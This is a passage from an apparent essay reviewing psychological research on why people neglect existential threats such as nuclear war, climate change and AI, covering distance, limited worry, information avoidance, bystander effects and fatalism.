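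People also give extinction a fairly low priority when it competes with other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans thought extinction within a century would be bad, while about a quarter thought it neither good nor bad. Sixty-three percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

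The median American in these surveys put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and said the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to be the top priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. With eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 30 percent chance to 2.4 billion.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked some people how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of one million would die before this became the top priority, then asked the same about all of humanity. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. Yet these people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than people who had not considered the city.

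In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most passed the practice questions, but their priorities were no different from those of an untrained group. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent in the untrained group.

The comparison with a city changed people's threshold but not their priorities, which suggests that difficulty grasping the size of the number was not the main reason they ranked extinction low. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the future. Someone with a relative on a hospital waiting list can understand what eight billion deaths would mean and still put healthcare first.

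## Why distant threats get little attention and are avoided in talk

Many psychologists and campaigners think people who understand a threat give it so little attention because it seems distant. Human extinction, for example, seems more remote than a relative's wait for hospital treatment. Other possible explanations are that nearer problems use up people's capacity for worry, or that people would rather not think about the threat.

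### Distance

According to *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s, people picture distant things more abstractly than near ones. The distance can be in time, place, likelihood or similarity to oneself. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

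Someone who pictures nuclear war as "the end of civilisation" may likewise never ask what to do about it this week. On this reading, distance reduces action, and campaigners should make the threat feel closer. But according to the theory, abstract thinking also makes people attend more to their values. A person who thinks of climate change as a question of justice might do more about it than one thinking about the price of a new boiler. The theory could therefore explain either more or less action on a distant threat.

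An unlikely or far-off danger also gives people less reason to change their private plans. According to the theory, though, distance changes how people think about a danger as well as how much of it they expect to face.

The theory began with a 1998 experiment in which Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to choose between two descriptions of each of 19 everyday activities. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or the more abstract "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. A random member of the next-year group would choose more abstract descriptions than a random member of the tomorrow group about 74 percent of the time.

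Calderon and colleagues repeated this experiment and a later one about place, and designed similar tests for the other two kinds of distance. Seventy-eight laboratories collected usable answers from 11,775 people, mostly students, in 27 countries and regions. Positive numbers in the table support the theory.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | New effect (95% interval) |
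|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | Moving to a flat nearby or in a far-off city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Similarity | Someone like or unlike themselves doing the activities | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

An effect of 0.08 means that people chose 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 instead of 9.1. The negative result for similarity probably has nothing to do with distance. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering, and participants described people similar to themselves more kindly. Once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was very close to zero.

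Other recent evidence also counts against the theory. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes repeats of 20 randomly chosen published studies, using samples two and a half times the original size, and reports that 19 of the repeats failed.

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory reply that the multi-laboratory project included many inattentive participants and people who were not answering in their native language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that some of the imagined distances were weak or confusing. They also report finding an effect of distance in time in both a reanalysis and a new experiment.

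Some of these complaints matter less than they seem to. About 17 percent of participants could not say afterwards what they had been asked to imagine, but excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08. Results did not differ noticeably between countries or languages. Calderon and colleagues also found that allowing for the flattering wording raised the effect of time to 0.12, so the defenders may be right that the effect is real, though it is still very small. Painting a room next year is a poor substitute for a nuclear war, so the theory might do better with real threats, but its supporters would have to show that.

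These experiments tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract. Distance could still discourage action in some other way. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence on that in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, and they argue that most people don't see climate change as distant. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* that 12 of the 27 opinion polls in that review showed a consistent majority who thought climate change was already happening or would be within a few years. In one poll, 82 percent of European, 76 percent of American and 98 percent of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives.

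The wording of the question affects the answers, as it did in the AI polls. In a British poll that asked about *significant* effects, only 21 percent said they had already felt them. A person can also notice hotter summers and still think the dangerous effects of climate change won't come until the 2080s.

The review found no consistent link between how distant climate change seemed to people and how much they did about it. In some studies, people who saw it as more distant did less. Others found no relationship, and in a few, these people did more, especially if they thought the harm would fall on poorer countries. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) adds that the review covered 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change seemed, with very little sign that this led people to act. For example, people who watched videos about local damage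 had much the same intentions as people who watched videos about damage far away.

In a larger experiment that is sometimes cited on the other side, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*). *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* points out that making climate change feel closer strengthened belief that it is a threat more than any other intervention did. The increase was only 2.3 percent. Participants could also do a tedious task that would pay for real trees, and none of the interventions got them to do more of it. Making the threat feel closer therefore seems to change people's opinions slightly and to have almost no effect on how much effort they make.

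Climate change may be a special case, since its first effects have arrived. Nobody has lived through a nuclear war between great powers or an AI takeover, so both may seem more distant. The finding that attempts to reduce distance failed is more likely to apply to these threats than the poll results are.

### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so they worry less about one threat when they become more worried about another. Concern about the climate seemed to follow this pattern after the 2008 financial crisis. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* summarises surveys of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, in which concern tended to fall in hard times, particularly when unemployment rose. But a recession also changes what politicians and newspapers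 talk about, so the surveys can't show that worry about jobs made people worry less about the climate.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because it gave almost everyone the same new worry within a few weeks. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. On the fourth, the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. Even in lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33 percent thought the reverse.

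Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, followed 7,998 people in Norway from January 2020 to January 2021 and found a small fall in worry about climate change, mostly among those born before 1980. In the full samples for the two years, which included people who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. If worry about the virus had caused this, the people most afraid of infection should have shown the largest fall. They did not, and they tended to be slightly more worried about the climate than other people. Infections were fairly rare in Norway, though, and few people there were very afraid of catching the virus, so that fear may have been too weak to displace much worry about the climate. In Germany, *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) found that people became more concerned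 about health and the economy without becoming less concerned about the environment.

People talked about climate change much less after the pandemic began. In Evensen and colleagues' collection of about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in the months after March 2020. Extra tweets about other things could explain the whole fall only if the total number of tweets had more than doubled.

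Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people's attention to COVID-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change did not. The researchers conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who proposed the original idea, was one of the researchers who made this correction.

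The difference between attention and worry could come partly from how researchers measure them. An interviewer has to mention climate change to ask how worried someone is about it, and the mention itself may increase the worry. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues in which people found an environmental risk more frightening after attending to it even briefly. A woman who had not thought about the climate since March could be reminded of it by a survey in June, feel the old worry return and report it accurately. The panels show that people were still worried when interviewed, but not how often they worried between interviews.

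Limited attention could explain why people who sincerely tell pollsters that they fear nuclear war or AI seldom raise the subject themselves. It also makes it less surprising that voters who expect extinction from AI hardly ever rank AI among their top two issues.

### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI companies worry that talk of extinction uses up concern for harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various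 outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms on the same scale also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

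One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, with 3,000 participants, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistically significant after correction. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The larger experiment deserves more weight, but "do not distract" slightly overstates the results.

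The experiments share a limitation with the pandemic panels, because Hoes and Gilardi named each harm when they asked about it, so participants never had to choose what to think about. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. The critics are often more concerned about legislators and funders, who have fixed budgets and crowded timetables. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk draws funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

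### Preferring not to know

Limited attention would affect even someone with no feelings about a threat. *Information avoidance* is choosing not to get information that a person knows exists and could easily obtain. For example, a genetic test shows with near certainty whether someone whose parent had Huntington's disease will develop it, yet most people at risk never take the test. The economist Emily Oster and her colleagues found that untested people tended to be optimistic about their health and planned for retirement much as if they did not carry the gene.

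The economists Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi studied a milder form of avoidance in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009). They reasoned that a loss hurts more once an investor has seen the exact figure, so investors can avoid some of the pain by not looking after they hear that the market has fallen, and can enjoy checking after they hear that it has risen. In data on Scandinavian and American investors, people checked their accounts more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. In a later study of retirement accounts at Vanguard, Loewenstein, Seppi and two colleagues found that log-ins fell by 9.5 percent after market declines.

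An investor who doesn't log in after the market falls already knows roughly what has happened and is avoiding the details. Many people seem to do the same with nuclear war or AI, accepting that the danger is serious but not reading past the headline. The log-in data have other possible explanations, though. Some investors may check after a rise because they are thinking of selling, and others may enjoy good news without much minding bad news. Most retirement savers don't need to do anything after a bad day, and a financial adviser might tell them not to look.

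People sometimes seek out information when a threat grows. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, internet searches about nuclear war jumped, and pharmacies in several European countries sold out of iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine in fallout. The ostrich effect would have led people to search less. Perhaps people look for bad news when it might tell them what to buy or where to go, and avoid it when it can only upset them. If so, much apparent avoidance depends on whether people think they can act.

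### Reminders of death

*Terror management theory* attributes avoidance to the fear of death. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argue that people know they will die and would be overwhelmed by terror if they dwelt on it. When people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or tell themselves that death is a long way off. Once the thought has left their awareness, they defend themselves indirectly by holding more tightly to things that will outlast them, such as their nation or religion. The theory implies that extinction should be especially hard to face, because none of these things would survive it.

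In the usual experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else, such as watching television. All then read an essay praising their country and another criticising it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will prefer the patriotic essay's author by a wider margin. A 2010 review pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of 0.35, or a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations.

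*Many Labs 4*, a project led by the psychologist Richard Klein, repeated one of the classic experiments in many laboratories, some of which followed advice from experts on the theory. It found no effect with or without the advice. Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied that the project had departed from its plan, which set a minimum number of participants for each laboratory. When they included only the laboratories that met that minimum, the version with expert advice did show an effect.

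The complaint about the plan was fair, but the published version of the project, from 2022, still found no effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions. A separate team led by the statistician Julia Haaf tried many rules for deciding whom to include. Most analyses gave evidence against an effect, and the estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations. The experts' version may have a small effect in some conditions, but an effect of the size in the 2010 review now looks very unlikely.

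*Many Labs 4* tested the indirect defences, in which people cling to their country or culture. It did not test whether people push away conscious thoughts of death, which is the part of the theory most relevant to ignoring nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners and policy researchers, lists mortality avoidance among the barriers to messages about extinction from AI. This is plausible, but to support it, researchers would need to show that such messages make people think of their own deaths and that people turn away for that reason. Life insurers also remind people of death, yet many people buy their policies.

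### A town that knew and did not talk

The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied avoidance as something people do together. Her book *Living in Denial* (2011) describes the winter of 2000–01, which she spent in a rural Norwegian town she calls Bygdaby. The snow came very late that winter. The ski slopes needed artificial snow to open, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. Residents noticed all this, many of them connected it with global warming, and hardly anyone in the 46 interviews doubted the science. But Norgaard found almost no sign that this awareness affected the town's politics or daily routines.

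She attributes this to unwritten rules about what people should talk about and feel. Someone might remark on the strange weather and mention climate change, and the conversation would move on. People at political meetings kept to local problems that the town could solve. Teachers felt they should give their pupils hope. Adults, and men in particular, expected one another to stay calm and in control. Talking at length about climate change broke these rules because it made people feel afraid, helpless and guilty. The guilt was sharper in Norway, which had grown rich by selling oil. When the subject did come up, residents had ready ways to ease the discomfort, such as pointing out that Norway was a small country or that Americans were worse.

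Norgaard calls this *socially organised denial*. Together, the residents kept the facts out of ordinary life, though they did not deny them. Such silence can also lead neighbours to misjudge how much the others care.

An ethnography is good evidence that something like this can happen. A researcher who lives in a town for months can hear what people say outside interviews, notice when a conversation stalls, and see what happens to someone who keeps going. A questionnaire would have recorded only that the residents were informed and concerned. But Norgaard studied only one town, so she couldn't show how common such rules are or, without a comparison, that they caused the inaction. Even if the residents had talked freely, they might have concluded that a small town could do little about the world's climate, which was close to the truth. We would also need to know how much they discussed large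 subjects that made nobody feel guilty, such as the future of the pension system. If they seldom did, their silence about the climate would be less telling. Silences are also hard to interpret, because a person who changes the subject may be frightened or just bored.

### Not thinking and trying not to think

A person who never thinks about nuclear war can look the same as one who works at not thinking about it. Both tell a pollster they are worried and then talk about football. But they would probably respond differently to a reminder. The first might welcome it and even act on it, while the second has reasons to avoid it, and more reminders could make them try harder to avoid the subject.

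Asking people directly helps only a little in telling avoidance from inattention. Gregersen, Doran and Storelv (2023), in *Self-reported reasons for (not) being worried about climate change*, asked 2,001 Norwegians to write why they were or were not worried. Such answers can identify people who know that they avoid the subject. But someone who avoids it successfully may honestly write that it doesn't come up much, and an inattentive person would write the same.

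What people choose to read is better evidence of why they ignore a threat than the reasons they give. Researchers could offer people a free article about the risk of nuclear war and vary how bad they say the news in it is. Inattentive people should be at least as likely to open the article when the news is worse, because worse news is more important. Avoiders should be less likely to open it, and some might give up a small payment not to see it. Avoiders should become more willing to read the article if it also promises something useful to do. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't provide this evidence, because the researchers assigned the headlines that participants saw.

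Researchers could also message people at random moments to ask how often they think about a threat and what they do when they think of it. People with little attention to spare should seldom think of it and should feel no particular relief when the thought passes. People who are avoiding the thought should report that it comes back and that they turn to something else. Some of them will already have done what they can about the threat. For example, a woman who gives money to an arms control group every month but refuses to read about missiles at bedtime is avoiding information while still acting on the problem.

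## Why people wait for others to act

People who take a threat seriously and are willing to think about it may still do nothing because others could act instead. This is called diffusion of responsibility. In pluralistic ignorance, people see that others are calm and conclude that nothing much is wrong. Even someone who sees the danger and feels responsible may hold back for fear of being wrong and looking foolish in front of everyone.

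These processes need different remedies. Putting one person in charge of a problem deals with diffusion of responsibility, but it won't help if that person has concluded from their colleagues' calm that there is no problem.

### Smoke and a seizure

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published two experiments that remain the best-known evidence on waiting for others to act. In one of them, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room while white smoke from a vent gradually filled it. Some participants were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

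In the other experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in separate rooms discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of someone who mentioned being prone to seizures, and who later began to stammer and choke and called for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The smoke figures in the table come from *Bystander Apathy*, a 2009 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

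| Emergency | Who else was there | Reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Nobody | 75% of people |
| Smoke | Two actors who ignored it | 10% of people |
| Smoke | Two other ordinary participants | 38% of groups |
| Seizure | No other listeners | 85% of people |
| Seizure | One other listener | 62% of people |
| Seizure | Four other listeners | 31% of people |

The seizure figures count only people who went for help before the voice cut out, about two minutes into the seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported it, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

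This experiment isolates diffusion of responsibility fairly well, because participants could not see whether the other listeners looked calm, and the other listeners could not see them overreact. Participants worried about making fools of themselves in front of the experimenter, but lone listeners did too. The experiment can't distinguish a weaker sense of duty from a reasonable guess that somebody else had already gone for help.

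The people who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants were still deciding whether to help. Participants also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected them, although it clearly had. So people who explain why they do nothing about a threat may overlook the influence of others.

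In the smoke-filled room, people could see one another and were in danger themselves. Diffusion of responsibility explains little of the fall in reporting from 75 to 10 percent, because someone sitting with two actors who plainly weren't going to move had little reason to think they were dealing with the smoke. Latané and Darley found that people who stayed had usually decided that the smoke was something harmless, such as steam. When three ordinary participants reassure one another in this way, it is called pluralistic ignorance. But embarrassment would also have kept people in their seats, and an embarrassed person might say afterwards that they had thought it was steam. The sample was also tiny, since the 38 percent for groups of three ordinary participants was three groups out of eight.

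In a later experiment, Latané and Darley used closed-circuit television to vary whether each person could see another bystander and whether that bystander could see them. People helped least when they could both see and be seen, which suggests that all three processes contribute.

### The Kitty Genovese story

Darley and Latané started from a newspaper story. In March 1964, a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York. Two weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour and that nobody had phoned the police during the attack. Textbooks repeated this account for decades.

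In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) checked the story against the trial transcript and other legal records and found that the evidence did not support it. Three of the trial witnesses had seen Genovese with her attacker, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One saw two people standing close together and went back to bed. Another shouted, and the attacker left. Genovese then got up and walked around the corner, out of sight. The attacker came back and killed her in a stairwell that only one of the known witnesses could see.

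The Bulletin's *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), an obituary of the murderer, adds that two people did call the police and that a neighbour held Genovese until they arrived. Some other neighbours behaved badly, and the prosecutor later said he had not called two witnesses because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury. But many people who heard the screams thought lovers or drunks were quarrelling. They failed to recognise an emergency, which is different from recognising one and leaving it to others. As Manning and colleagues stress, the errors in the story do not invalidate the experiments it inspired.

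### Why a crowd can be safer than one bystander

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of lone bystanders would help, an effect of that size would mean roughly 36 percent help when others are present. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the attacker was still present and when helping carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it more upsetting, so they are more likely to help.

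In an earlier experiment by Fischer, the presence of others reduced helping far less when the attacker was more dangerous. The Psychologist reports that when a small, skinny man became violent towards a woman, 50 percent of lone participants went to help her, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When the man was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. The 2011 meta-analysis found that the bystander effect was weaker on average in dangerous emergencies and disappeared only in certain ones. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* therefore overstates the finding when it cites the meta-analysis as evidence that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies.

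In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10 percent with each additional bystander. At that rate, ten more bystanders would raise an 80 percent chance of intervention to about 91 percent.

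Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures as interventions, which may have raised the intervention rate they reported. But the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted. The cameras covered city centres full of bars, and people may behave differently elsewhere. The study also did not test whether each bystander was less likely to help in a larger crowd.

A crowd can still be safer even if each person in it is less likely to help. When *n* people decide separately and each helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. In the seizure experiment, a lone listener had an 85 percent chance of reporting the emergency before the voice cut out. Five listeners with a 31 percent chance each would together have had an 84 percent chance. The victim would have been about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, but it would have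 come later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds after the seizure began, there was about a 50 percent chance that a lone listener had gone for help, and no chance that any of five listeners had.

The same formula greatly overestimates how often groups would report the smoke in the smoke-filled room. If three people each had a 75 percent chance of reporting it and decided separately, 98 percent of groups would have reported it, but only 38 percent did. Having more people present makes help more likely when they decide separately, but can make it less likely when they take cues from one another. People in a street can also see one another, but a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, so a stranger's calm face probably influences them less.

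The 2025 review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* concludes from camera studies that getting bystanders to intervene isn't the main problem in serious emergencies. That may well be true of fights outside bars, but the review also cites a study in which the level of danger did not affect whether people intervened. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2011 meta-analysis. People may respond more to how clear an emergency is than to how dangerous it is.

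### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can also fail to act when everyone understands the danger and nobody fears embarrassment. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one person's effort is enough to protect everybody. If nobody acts, each of the *N* people loses *b*. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Each person is therefore better off acting only if nobody else does.

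Suppose the players are alike and can't consult one another, so each stays out with the same probability, *q*. Acting is worth *b* − *c*. Staying out is worth *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 people acts, which has a probability of 1 − *q*^(*N*−1). In equilibrium, the two options must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).

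So *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). The table shows the results when *c* is a quarter of *b*.

| People | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

Each person acts less often in a larger group, as expected, but surprisingly the group as a whole also fails more often. A person is willing to act only if there is at least a 25 percent chance that no one else will. In equilibrium that chance is exactly 25 percent, whether there are two people or a hundred. The group fails when no one else acts and this person doesn't either, so failure becomes more likely as the group grows and this person acts less often.

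Diekmann connected the volunteer's dilemma with diffusion of responsibility, but players in this game can fail to act without feeling less duty or misreading anyone, because each wants to avoid the burden of acting. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the rest never do. To reach one, the group needs a way to choose that person, which is why first-aid instructors tell people to point at one bystander and ask them to call an ambulance.

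Large groups do much better in the laboratory than this theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In the group of about 100, the theory predicts that less than 1 percent will volunteer, but 21 percent did. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although the theory predicts none in about half of the groups that size playing at the lower cost. Among the groups of three, 67 percent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher one.

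Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. They attribute this to some randomness in people's choices. Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, found the same pattern when participants could help someone in need, and attributes it to a mix of selfish and altruistic people. If 5 percent of people would act whatever the others did, a group of 100 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Bystander Effect*, found that people gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up better off.

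### Threats that last for years

Darley and Latané ended their experiment after six minutes, and nobody who had failed to report the seizure within three minutes after it ended ever did so. With nuclear war or AI, people have years to notice that nobody has solved the problem, talk to one another and give particular people the job, which should weaken diffusion of responsibility. The longer time also means that "somebody else is dealing with it" is often partly true, since governments, for example, employ people to prevent nuclear war.

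Slow threats are usually harder to recognise than a fight or a seizure, which should make pluralistic ignorance stronger. If danger encourages helping mainly by making an emergency obvious, even the danger of extinction won't encourage people to help while they still disagree about whether the threat exists.

The biggest difference is that responding to these threats usually takes many people. Suppose one person in a thousand will act whatever everyone else does. A crowd of 10,000 will almost certainly contain somebody who phones the police, but a campaign that needs one person in fifty will fail if only those people join. So the reassuring results from street cameras and large laboratory groups don't apply to such campaigns.

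*Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing the best amount of something that benefits all its members. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac et al. tested groups of 4 to 100 people in games where everyone could contribute, and their results contradict the view that larger groups necessarily do worse. But a country is far larger than any of these groups, and players in a laboratory know exactly what a contribution will achieve.

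When countering a threat takes many people, someone who learns that many others are willing to act may join because the effort now has a chance of success, or stay at home because it can succeed without them. The economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues tested this among university students before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016. Students who learned that more of their fellow students planned to march than they had thought became less likely to go themselves.

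### Misjudging what others think

People seem to underestimate how many others want action on climate change. In 2022, Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber published a survey of about 6,000 Americans. Between 66 and 80 percent supported each of several major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37 to 43 percent did. Peter Andre and his colleagues reported a similar gap in 2024 from surveys of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent would.

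Part of the gap could come from guesswork, since people who don't know tend to choose a number near 50 percent, which is too low when the true figure is 69 percent. But the average guesses were below 50 percent, so guesswork can't explain the whole gap. People may also have been guessing what others would really do instead of what they would tell an interviewer. If far fewer than 69 percent would actually pay, a guess of 43 percent might be too high.

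The surveys also don't show how the mistake arises. People may infer indifference from their neighbours' silence, as they might have done in Norgaard's Norwegian town, and that would be pluralistic ignorance. They could instead have got the wrong impression from politicians or from news reports about opponents of climate policy.

Correcting the mistake has had mixed results. In a US experiment, Andre and his colleagues found that people gave more to a climate charity after learning how many other Americans tried to fight global warming or thought that people should. But in the 63-country climate experiment, telling people how many of their compatriots saw climate change as an emergency did not get them to do more work to pay for trees. It may be easier to persuade people to give away money that a researcher has offered them than to give up their own time. Pollsters could look for the same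 mistake about AI by asking people whether they are worried and what share of the public they think is worried.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky applied the smoke-filled room experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He argued that smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

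Yudkowsky predicted that no event would give people an unmistakable signal of the danger from AI before it was too late. There would be signs, but people could always dispute them, and experts might believe the technology was decades away until shortly before it arrived. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. So Yudkowsky thought that people who waited for such a signal before working on the danger would wait too long.

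Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She argued that people often respond to dangers without such a signal, and that concern can gradually become less embarrassing. Campaigns against climate change and nuclear weapons grew this way. Real alarms are also less decisive than the original argument suggests, since people often check with others after hearing one.

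Later events support parts of both arguments. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that, people who worried about AI were much harder to dismiss as cranks, which fits Grace's view that embarrassment can fade gradually. But researchers still disagree about what the AI break-ins of summer 2026 meant, much as Yudkowsky expected.

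Few people ranked AI among the most important issues in 2026 polls, even though concern about it had become respectable. This suggests that fear of looking foolish was not the main obstacle to acting. The comparison with a fire alarm may be incomplete, because people who hear an alarm know what to do, and leaving the building protects them even if nobody else leaves. Most people who hear a warning about AI don't know what to do, and few of the things an ordinary person could do would work unless many others acted too.

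## Fatalism: the belief that nothing one does will help

People who know how little one person can achieve may conclude, for different reasons, that nothing they do will help. Some think God or fate has already decided the outcome. Some think the danger is too great for anyone to reduce. Others think people could reduce it together, but that their own contribution would be too small to matter.

Health researchers have separate names for some fatalistic beliefs. *Adapting a religious health fatalism measure for use in Muslim populations* describes religious fatalism as the belief that God controls or predetermines a person's health, and cancer fatalism as the belief that anyone with cancer will inevitably die. A doctor could answer cancer fatalism with survival rates, but these might not persuade a patient who believes God has already set the time of their death.

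People can also hold a belief that sounds fatalistic without being fatalists. In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) asked 851 US adults to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.1 for "The spread of covid-19 is controlled by forces that I cannot influence", but 5.5 for "I can help to stop the spread of covid-19". Both statements can be true, since one person can avoid infecting a neighbour but can't control a pandemic.

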